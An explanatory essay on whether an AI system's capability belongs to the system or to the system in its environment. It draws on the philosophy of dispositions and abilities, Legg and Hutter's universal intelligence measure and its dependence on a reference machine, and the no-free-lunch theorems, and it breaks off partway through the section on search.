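# Is capability a property of the AI system or of the system in its environment? What AI safety arguments assume

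## What it means to say that a system can do something

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a system's capability is what it can do, such as pass a law exam or find a flaw in a bank's security. Whether it succeeds always depends partly on the task, the tools available and what its surroundings allow. It is therefore unclear whether a capability belongs to the system alone or to the system together with its surroundings. The answer matters for AI safety because many arguments about the risks of AI treat capability, or "intelligence", as an amount within a system that grows from one model to the next and may at some point become dangerous.

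Suppose someone asks a language model for yesterday's closing price of a share, months after the model's training ended. With an internet connection, the model runs a search, finds the price on a stock exchange's page and answers correctly. Without one, it either gives no figure or makes one up. The model itself is the same in both cases. Two people may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the model can report share prices.

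Researchers sometimes vary the surroundings on purpose. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines three capabilities for one model on one task. The task has prerequisites, smaller questions on whose answers it builds. The experimenters supply the right answers to these, or supply nothing, or supply wrong ones, and each time they take the probability that the model gets the main task right:

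Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means success on the task, and "do" means that the experimenters set the condition a themselves. The paper calls the result the model's "natural" capability when nothing is supplied, its "resilience" capability when wrong answers are supplied, and its "intrinsic" capability when right answers are supplied. Supplying right answers removes one source of failure, but "intrinsic" is too strong a name for a result that still depends on those answers, which are part of the model's surroundings.

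### A table of performances

An agent, or policy, is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to its next action. The environment is everything that turns the agent's actions into further observations and results, including tools, other agents and physical limits. A task is a job together with a rule for scoring the outcome. Performance, written V(agent, environment), is how well an agent does in an environment by that rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a job that can only succeed or fail, V is the probability of success.

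The following example uses three agents and invented figures. A is a large language model with a broad memory but little skill with tools. B is a smaller model trained to use tools. C is a fixed script that has built-in arithmetic and copies the top search result if there is a network.

| Agent | Fact-checking, with network | Fact-checking, no network | Accounts, with spreadsheet | Accounts, no spreadsheet |
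|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large model) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B (tool-trained model) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C (script) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agents rank in a different order in every column, so we can't say which is the most capable without specifying the surroundings and tools. C scores 0.70 on accounts with or without a spreadsheet. This is roughly how an intrinsic capability would look, meaning an ability that the system would keep to the same degree in any surroundings, though two columns cover very few of the possibilities. The other abilities in the table are environment-relative, meaning that they belong to a system together with a stated task, tools and surroundings.

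Each cell is also an estimate from a limited number of tries, so it is hard to show that a model cannot do a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a study of how training changes a model's reasoning, counts a task as out of reach when the model's chance of success is negligible, and as within reach only when that chance clears a set margin, which excludes lucky guesses. If a model fails all 128 tries, the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence that its chance of success on each try is below about 3/128, or 0.023, because a model with that chance would fail 128 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. But a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is also below that limit, and whether it can do the task in practice depends on its environment. It will almost always fail if the environment permits one attempt, but it is almost certain to succeed if the environment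 permits a thousand and something in it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Mass, weight and the key to a door

Philosophers distinguish between intrinsic properties, which a thing has purely in virtue of the way it is, and extrinsic properties, which it has in virtue of how it interacts with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives a body's mass as an example of the first and its weight as an example of the second, and adds that the intuitive distinction probably runs several related ones together. An older version of the entry includes a test from the philosopher David Lewis. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in extrinsic ones. A copied file is very nearly a perfect duplicate of an AI model, whereas perfect duplicates of most objects exist only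 in thought experiments.

Abilities are less straightforward than mass because, like fragility and other dispositions, they concern what would happen. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, follows C. B. Martin in rejecting the obvious analysis of dispositions, which is that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would give that response on undergoing the stimulus. On that analysis, a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will protect a fragile glass by casting a spell that toughens it if anything strikes it, before it can break. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis argues that it is still fragile because it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, and exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Similarly, if an administrator cuts the network connection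 whenever a model starts a search, the model fails every time, even though it is no different in itself from a copy that succeeds.

Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who hurts anyone who bothers him. Lewis does not want to call this a disposition of Willie's, because the property that causes the harm belongs to the brother. A mediocre model that can pass its work to a much better one is in Willie's position. To exclude such cases, Lewis's revised analysis requires an intrinsic basis. A thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would jointly cause r, with B including everything that the thing's intrinsic properties contribute to the result.

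If Lewis is right, two exact copies of agent B have the same row in the table. Each would score 0.90 at fact-checking with a network, even while neither has one, and moving them to a different environment would not change this. The row as a whole therefore belongs to the agent, which supports talking about what a model "itself" can do. But the row contains four numbers, one for each environment listed, and Lewis's principle gives no rule for combining them into a single number. Anyone who argues that *the* capability of a system rises past a threshold also needs such a rule.

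Other philosophers doubt that every disposition is intrinsic. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out in 1980 that his key is disposed to open his front door, and that it would lose this disposition if someone changed the lock, even though the key itself stayed the same. George Molnar replied that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. Jennifer McKitrick (2003) argues that this reply fails, and she adds weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability as dispositions that depend on surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions follows her in treating the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic as false, but Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) disputes both her definition and her examples.

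Software has many cases like that of the key and the lock. Suppose a model can break into a company's servers until the company installs a patch. Following Molnar, one could say that the model still has the ability to exploit flaws of that type. Following McKitrick, one could say that it has lost an ability it really had. I doubt that much in AI safety depends on which view is right, as long as the writer states which ability is meant. A laboratory that tests a model once and then releases it wants to know about the ability that survives the patch, while the company wants to know whether the model can break into its own servers.

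### The tennis player without a racquet

"Can" has two senses in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates them with a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court without a racquet, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one, since she has trained for it and has served many times. Similarly, the language model without a network has the general ability to look up share prices but not the specific ability. It lacks an affordance, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's word for a possibility of action that an agent's surroundings provide, such as eating an apple or walking on a trail.

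A general ability requires success across many situations, not just one. In an example that Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, takes from Tony Honoré, a typist who claims she can type sixty words a minute is claiming more than that she once did it by a fluke. Jaster builds on this to argue that an agent has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This account implies that abilities come in degrees, which fits the fact that an archer who always hits the target is better than one who sometimes misses. Jaster suspects that specific abilities come in degrees too. Of two equally good pianists, the one who has drunk too much coffee this morning is less able to play a difficult piece now.

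The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman similarly analyse dispositions by counting situations. On their account, something has a disposition if the response would follow in a suitable proportion of cases. The encyclopedia's entry on dispositions lists problems with this approach. There are infinitely many cases, and some should count for more than others, perhaps because they are closer to how things actually are, but nobody has a principled way to set the weights. Anyone who wants to say *how* capable an AI system is in general faces the same problems.

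Two further distinctions in the literature on ability help with AI. Simon Kittle distinguishes abilities that an agent can exercise in a wide range of circumstances from those it can exercise in only a few, such as a tennis serve that works only on a good court without wind. This differs from the distinction between general and specific abilities, because two players who both lack a racquet today can still differ in the range of conditions in which their serves work. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which an agent has because of its internal constitution and shares with any exact duplicate, from wide abilities, which depend on both its constitution and its surroundings. In her terms, a model that can't do something in a safety test on a locked-down computer lacks the wide ability but may still have the narrow one.

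### Five ways to drop the environment

Arguments about AI risk usually need one score per agent, but the table gives four. There are at least five ways to reduce the table to a single verdict, and each requires an assumption.

One can pick a single environment and ignore the rest. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models, work like this. This assumes that the chosen environment represents the ones that matter, and in the table any of the three agents can rank first depending on which environment's column is chosen. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) disputes even that one benchmark is one condition, since a broad test of knowledge may mix plain recall with multi-step reasoning. The paper instead groups test items that share similar conditions, across benchmarks if necessary, and counts a pattern as capability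 only if it stays stable over such groups. This method chooses the column, or a few columns, more carefully, but the result still depends on that choice.

Averaging uses every column, and each environment needs a weight, which is its share of the average. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.55 and C has 0.45. If the two columns with a tool get 40 per cent each and the other two get 10 per cent each, B leads A by 0.73 to 0.58. If those weights are reversed, A leads with 0.52 and B drops to 0.37, behind C. Even C comes first, with 0.60, if the last column gets 70 per cent and the others get 10 per cent each. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence averages over all computable environments, which is a far wider range of columns, but the choice of weights still has to be defended.

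If one agent wins in every column, nobody has to defend a choice of weights, because every weighted average ranks that agent first. A prediction that some future system will outdo people at every task is a claim of this kind. But requiring a win in every column often leaves agents unranked. It can't rank any pair in the table. B, for example, beats C in three of the four columns but loses in the last.

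Psychologists who study human intelligence instead use factor analysis, which infers a hidden common factor from how scores on different tests rise and fall together. This assumes that the scores share a cause, and that a factor found in one population of agents and tests holds outside it. In the invented table, the first and last columns add up to 1.10 for every agent, so agents that do better at fact-checking with a network do worse at accounts without a spreadsheet, and no single ability could raise both scores. Three agents prove nothing, but the example shows that a common factor has to be found in data rather than assumed. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses a related problem. If an agent exploring a three-dimensional space fails to reach a reward that has gone out of sight, the cause might be poor memory, poor navigation or a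 failure to understand that hidden things still exist. The paper's method estimates several abilities at once from the pattern of results over many tasks and, unlike factor analysis, does not need a population of agents to compare.

The last procedure scores each agent by its best result in any environment, which is 0.90 for B and 0.70 for both A and C. People who worry about misuse have reason to prefer it, since an attacker will choose the environment. It assumes that someone can and will supply the favourable environment. It also needs a limit on what the environment may contain. If that includes a note with the answer on it, or a far stronger model to consult, nearly any agent that can copy text scores 1, but the credit belongs to the note or the stronger model. Even with a sensible limit, testers try only some of the permitted environments, so the best result they record is a lower bound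 on the agent's best possible result.

### Realists and pluralists

AI researchers disagree about whether a single score per system is worth looking for, according to Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists, in the paper's sense, hold that intelligence is one universal process, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims and hold that there are many capacities, which make sense only in the contexts that shaped them and have no common scale.

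Oldenburg and colleagues use the desert ant as a test case. It finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, a method that would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists can answer that ants and forest animals solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a label that human analysts put on two different problems. The difference in how well the ant's method works in the two places doesn't decide between these views, because realism as Oldenburg and colleagues describe it allows different systems to be best under different constraints. They acknowledge that pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and one has to ask relational questions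 instead, such as how dangerous a system is to others.

On this account, the two camps draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Scaling laws are smooth curves that relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training. Realists think these curves suggest convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists think they show that developers have got better at their own benchmarks. When a model fails at something, realists see a missing component that engineers can add, and pluralists see a mismatch of kind. Oldenburg and colleagues' main contrast is between Sébastien Bubeck and co-workers, who in 2023 described OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete general intelligence, and Melanie Mitchell, who had warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards a general one. But Mitchell's paper dates from 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out, so the pair illustrates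 two outlooks better than two readings of one result.

They trace views of risk to the same source. Realists worry about a superintelligent system that pursues its goals across every domain, and tend to favour rules that apply at a given level of capability. Pluralists worry about harm in particular uses, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, and favour rules for each application, as in the European Union's AI Act. This is plausible as a description of tendencies, though it rests on selected texts rather than a survey of researchers. The logical connection is loose, because someone who thinks that abilities are many and separate can still fear a system that has enough of the dangerous ones, and someone who believes in a single scale may expect AI to move up it slowly.

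Realism in this sense also combines the claim that intelligence is real with the claim that it is one thing, though the paper concedes in a note that the two are separable. Someone who accepts Lewis's view of dispositions may well hold that a model's whole row of performances is a real fact about the model but that no single number sums it up.

Many writers hold mixed views, and Oldenburg and colleagues treat their two positions as ends of a spectrum. A researcher can believe in one universal process and still test each domain separately because no universal measure is practical yet. Another can believe in many kinds of intelligence and try to break each one down into algorithms. Large benchmarks often keep subject areas separate but rank models by their total score. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside take both superintelligence and harm to society seriously in their 2023 overview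 of catastrophic AI risks.

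## Legg and Hutter's measure: averaging over all computable environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most developed attempt to justify a set of weights. After collecting about 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically, so that any agent, from a fly to a superintelligent machine, has a single score. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) classifies their definition as one that treats intelligence as a relationship between agent and environment. Legg and Hutter, however, present the score as an absolute measure of the agent, not tied to any culture or species. Whether the score can be both relational and absolute depends on how they construct it.

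### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, no strategy beats guessing one head every time, which wins half the rounds. With heavily biased coins, a player who keeps count of the results will soon overtake one who always guesses one head.

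The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment includes the rule that determines the reward. Chess with a reward for winning is therefore a different environment from chess with a reward for losing.

The timing of reward also matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer has earned 36 and the other agent 90, but after 1,000 the explorer has earned 936 and the other agent 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time horizon by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own built-in balance of early and late reward. The performance V(π, μ) of an agent π in an environment μ is its expected total reward there.

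### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can involve chance, as with dice and coins, and they include all of known physics. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all have the same positive weight.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Because 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests, Legg and Hutter conclude that using the razor well is part of being intelligent. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace the underlying theory of prediction, which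 Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, to Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice never to discard a theory that fits the facts. Solomonoff's method keeps every computable hypothesis but gives the simpler ones more weight.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than to list them. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The score is the weighted sum of the agent's performances:

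Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment can be complex in this sense and still be easy, for example if its observations are very intricate but it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight so that agents gain, on average, from assuming that the world is simple.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the ground for the weights. The argument does have a gap, because the razor is advice on what to believe when the evidence leaves several hypotheses open. Someone can follow it without agreeing that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complex one.

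### What the weights decide

Each term in the sum pairs the agent with one environment. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that adding the terms assumes that performances in different environments share a common scale. Lewis's view that a row of performances is a property of the agent applies even if the row is infinitely long, but the score Υ is a property of the agent only once we have chosen a reference machine, which determines the weights.

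Two environments are enough to show how much depends on this. Suppose that agent A scores 0.9 in a guessing game and 0.2 in a maze, while agent B scores 0.5 in the game and 0.6 in the maze. (These are new agents, unrelated to those in the earlier table.)

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1/2, maze 1/4 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 |
| Game 1/4, maze 1/2 | 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.325 | 0.125 + 0.30 = 0.425 |

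The difference between the two agents' scores is 0.4 times the difference between the weights. A therefore ranks higher exactly when the game has the shorter program, which depends on the reference machine.

The ranking is more stable for some simple agents. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that acts at random, one that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, one whose table goes back two steps, and one that also plans two steps ahead. Each should generally outscore the one before, since it can exploit every regularity its predecessor can, and more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the simple table-keeper because it excels only at chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and fails nearly everywhere else.

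AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability equal to its weight, updates these probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This maximises the sum that defines Υ. But no computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every object.

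### Rigging the reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect has almost no limit without a restriction like this on the machines.

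Their proofs rely on the fact that universal weights must be positive for every computable environment but can be tiny. A universal set of weights can therefore give any one environment 99.9 per cent of the total and share the remaining 0.1 per cent among all the others in their old proportions.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior around any computable policy, however silly, which serves as the dogma. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves just like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments while the agent follows the dogma, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The ordinary mixture itself gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. As long as AIXI follows the dogma, its observations are equally likely in either case, so it never gets evidence against the punishing environment. The probability of that environment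 therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), and the expected reward for departing from the dogma is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, AIXI keeps to the dogma whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. With a dogma that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3, while an agent that tosses a coin gets 1/2.

An optimal agent for one machine can thus be nearly the worst for another. Some computable policy scores very close to the minimum on the ordinary measure, and an AIXI with that policy as its dogma will score close to the minimum too. One can also leave AIXI unchanged and alter the measure, giving most of the weight to an environment that permanently gives no reward after AIXI's first action and full reward after any other. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent with a different first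 action scores at least 0.999.

The same method can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score, even the policy of doing nothing. If the dogma is "do nothing", the best possible agent also does nothing for all the steps that make a difference to the score. If only the first m steps count, there is even a machine on which all agents tie. Each of its programs begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right" at each step whose bit is 1. Every scrambling pattern has equal weight, so no action is better than another on average.

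### Ranking without weights

Ranking one agent above another only if it wins in every column avoids weights, but this rule left all three agents in the earlier table unranked. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments the rule never ranks one agent above another, even if it is relaxed to require only one win and no losses.

No agent is dominated by a rival across all computable environments. If a rival does better than an agent in some environment, there is a first history of observations and rewards after which the two choose different actions and the rival does better. A second environment can replay this history, then give full reward forever if the next action is the agent's and no reward forever if it is any other action. The agent beats the rival there. This second environment is computable even if the agent's whole policy is not, because its program needs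 to store only a finite history and one action.

So no future system will outperform people in every computable environment. People who predict that AI will beat humans at everything presumably have a narrower range of tasks in mind, such as all paid work. Such a prediction may well come true, because the range need not include environments designed to punish one particular choice, but whoever makes it has to say which tasks it covers.

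### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that their machines are contrived, and call them unnatural themselves. But it is difficult to define "unnatural" without relying on a machine that one already considers natural.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, made the most serious attempt to distinguish natural universal computers from unnatural ones. His idea was that unnatural computers are in general hard to imitate. For example, an odd computer might print a fixed random string of a million bits when its input is 0 and, when its input begins with 1, run the rest exactly as an ordinary universal computer would. The odd computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs about a million extra bits to imitate the odd one, because its input has to include the whole string.

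To make this precise, Müller imagined a random walk among all universal computers, in which each random input bit turns the current computer into another one that it can imitate. If the walk settled in the long run, it would spend more of its time at computers that are easy to imitate, and the share of time spent at each computer would be a natural weight for it. But Müller proved that the walk never settles. There is an endless chain of computers in which each turns into the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the chain forever and never return.

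Some restricted sets of computers do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set, and Müller found a reason why mathematics alone cannot. Relabelling all the outputs of any promising set by some computable rule, so that every computer prints a different string in place of the old one, produces an equally good candidate that gives different answers. Müller argues that every attempt to remove machine-dependence will meet this ambiguity. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the number of states and symbols in the reference machine, which would exclude the more extreme examples. But this limit still measures a machine's simplicity in only one of several possible formats for describing machines.

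### Short translations

A more modest reply is that the choice of machine matters little if the candidates can simulate each other with short programs. If a program of at most c bits translates in each direction between two machines, each environment's complexity differs by at most c bits between them. Each environment's weight, and therefore each agent's score, changes by at most a factor of 2^c.

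This guarantee holds, but it is very weak. In the example of the game and the maze, the two sets of weights differ by a factor of two, which corresponds to c = 1, and even that is enough to reverse the ranking. With c = 100, the factor is about 10^30, so an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine is guaranteed only a score above about 4 × 10^(−31) on the other. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, much shorter than any program that translates between two ordinary programming languages.

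The same guarantee is much more useful in pure prediction, where changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. A forecaster can make a hundred extra mistakes and still be right from then on, but an agent whose first action leads into a trap cannot recover. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable theorem can hold for AIXI.

They also give upper limits on the length of translations between their rigged machines and the ordinary one. For the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.001, the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a 10-bit translation. In the other direction, the translation is roughly as long as a description of the ordinary machine, the dogma and ε. A rule that demanded short translations both ways would exclude complicated dogmas, but not one as simple as "do nothing", which adds hardly anything to the length. The machine on which all agents tie would usually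 fail such a rule, since its limit is m bits, one for each step of the agent's life. To apply the rule, someone would first have to choose a reference machine to compare the candidates with.

### Testing agents on random programs

All of this concerns the worst case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested what happens in practice on one simple machine. They took BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces random symbols. They generated programs at random and used each as an environment. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling itself applies the measure's weighting, and an agent's unweighted average reward over the sample estimates its score. They discarded programs that ran for too long, never read the agent's actions or never produced any output.

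Legg and Veness tested an agent that acts at random, several standard learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with the random agent scoring zero and MC-AIXI scoring highest. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the other agents kept their order. Changing the number of symbols or the order of the outputs made no real difference.

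This is good evidence that the measure can behave sensibly, but weak evidence that the choice of machine is harmless, since they tried only one language, BF. They expected the choice to matter for agents of limited ability. A machine resembling Lisp, for example, would favour agents that are good with lists. They thought that very powerful agents such as AIXI would do well on any machine if they could first practise on sample environments. Practice might well help an ordinary AIXI on a rigged measure, since it could learn which opening moves are fatal. It would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which never departs from the actions its prior favours as long as they bring tolerable reward.

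Legg and Veness also suggested that a more complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by about how often it occurs in reality. This would make the score far more useful for predicting what an agent will do in the real world, and explicitly relative to that one environment.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes a step in this direction by using language models as reference machines. Each test item is a sequence to continue, such as the first letters of the chemical elements. An item's difficulty is roughly the number of bits needed to state a hint from which the reference model can find the continuation, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model then takes. A hint in ordinary words takes few bits because the model has learned from human writing. With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as the reference,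 difficulty correlated at −0.79 with the success of twelve tested models over 51 items, so fewer models tended to solve the harder items.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with two other reference models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with all three, but the order of weaker systems changed. On the Qwen3-14B scale, the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 falls to a third at a difficulty of 105 bits, compared with 94 bits for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the Phi-4 scale, Haiku is behind, at 97 bits compared with 125 for Flash-Lite. Chance may explain part of this, because the certified items were fairly few and differed between reference models. The pattern still fits Legg and Hutter's expectation that the order would be stable at the top and less stable among weaker systems.

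The test is not a full version of Legg and Hutter's measure, because the sequences do not respond to anything the examinee does. It is also not culturally neutral, since the items are in English and mostly Western in content. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this bias and says the dependence on the reference model is only partly addressed.

### Simple worlds and complex ones

Alexander (2019) makes a different complaint in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, that the Legg-Hutter score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. This is certainly fair for any single environment above 100 bits, whose weight is less than 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). Running a company or breaking into a bank's network surely takes more than 100 bits (about a dozen characters) to describe, so an agent could be hopeless at either with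 almost no effect on its score.

Complex environments may together count for more than Alexander allows, because there are so many of them. In Legg and Veness's sample, a significant share of the weight was on programs of 20 symbols or more, and by 30 symbols, or about 100 bits, they found many of the environments incomprehensible. The 100-bit figure also depends on the machine that runs the programs, since a machine that required a 100-bit password before every program would have no environments shorter than 100 bits. But even if complex environments matter as a group, most have nothing to do with companies or banks, so a high score is poor evidence of ability at any particular task people care about.

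Alexander instead treats environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. The result can't sensibly depend on a single environment, because for any agent, one can record its actions there and build a second agent that replays them and ignores everything it observes. Both agents earn the same reward, so reward in that environment can't distinguish an intelligent agent from a recording. The same argument counts against relying on one fixed benchmark.

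A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that, with finitely many voters, any voting method that meets certain reasonable conditions lets one voter decide everything. With infinitely many voters, other methods also meet the conditions. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which is in effect a complete list of the groups of environments that are large enough to win. Such lists exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can specify one. Different lists also produce different rankings. Alexander regards this as a strength, because different lists may correspond to different kinds of intelligence, but the ranking still depends on a choice, now of an ultrafilter instead of weights.

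### How researchers use the measure now

Recent papers mostly keep the form of the formula but change its terms. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which is about energy efficiency, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a chosen weight. This makes the score computable, but it also makes it an ordinary weighted average of test scores, whose credibility depends on the choice of tasks and weights. The score also depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm, so the same program can score differently on different computers.

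*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, uses the score to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence from human level through superintelligence to AIXI, but describes this use as "not literal". The paper notes that AIXI is best on average under its own weights, not in every environment. It concedes that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggests training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. If the range of all computable tasks seems too broad, the paper allows restricting it to tasks of present or future human interest. A strict restriction would cancel many of AIXI's guarantees, while a softer one would only shift the weights.

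Genewein and colleagues' working definition of superintelligence, which does not use the formula, requires a system to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because people with better tools can do more, and people who could first build a superintelligence would match it at any task.

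## The no-free-lunch theorems and the claim that no general intelligence exists

Legg and Hutter's score can rank agents because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s that if every problem has the same weight, every algorithm scores the same as random guessing. Researchers call these results the no-free-lunch theorems, because an algorithm loses on some problems whatever it gains on others. The theorems don't show that no intelligence, human or artificial, is general, though several well-known figures in AI have cited them as proof of this. Some of the same people add an argument about limited time and memory, which is harder to dismiss.

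### Three mushrooms

Suppose a learner has to label three mushrooms as edible or poisonous. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labelings. A teacher reveals that the first two mushrooms are edible. Two labelings still fit, one in which the third mushroom is edible and one in which it is poisonous. Whether the learner expects the pattern to continue or to break, its guess is right in one of these labelings and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels the teacher could reveal. Over all eight labelings, any fixed rule therefore gets the third mushroom right exactly four times, and tossing a coin gets it right four times on average.

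The proof works for any number of objects. For any object the learner has not seen, we can sort all the labelings into pairs that differ only on that object. Both labelings in a pair give the learner the same training data, so it gives the same answer for both and is right for one. Its score on unseen objects, averaged over all labelings, is therefore 50 per cent.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, drew some odd consequences from a more general version, including one about cross-validation. This standard way to choose between learning methods tests each method on data held back from training and keeps the best. Averaged over all problems, it does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

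This holds only if the score leaves out objects the learner has already seen, since any learner can memorise those, and counts every mistake equally. Wolpert (1995) showed that with squared error, some algorithms are better than others even without any assumptions about the problem. A learner that gives every mushroom a probability of one half of being edible has a squared error of 0.25 each time, while one that always commits to 0 or 1 averages 0.5. The most important condition is that all labelings have equal weight.

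Under these conditions, even the spread of scores is the same for every prediction rule. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Each rule is right three times in one history, twice in three histories, once in three histories, and never in the remaining one.

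### Searching through shuffled boxes

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search, where the task is to find the best of many options, such as the most effective mix of chemicals for a drug. A search algorithm tries an option, learns its value and uses that to choose the next. The proof assumes a finite number of options and values, ignores repeat visits, and judges an algorithm only by the values it has found, not by its computing time. All search algorithms do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible assignment of values to options. Someone who looks for a summit by walking downhill does as well on average as someone who climbs, because in most of the possible landscapes the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next.

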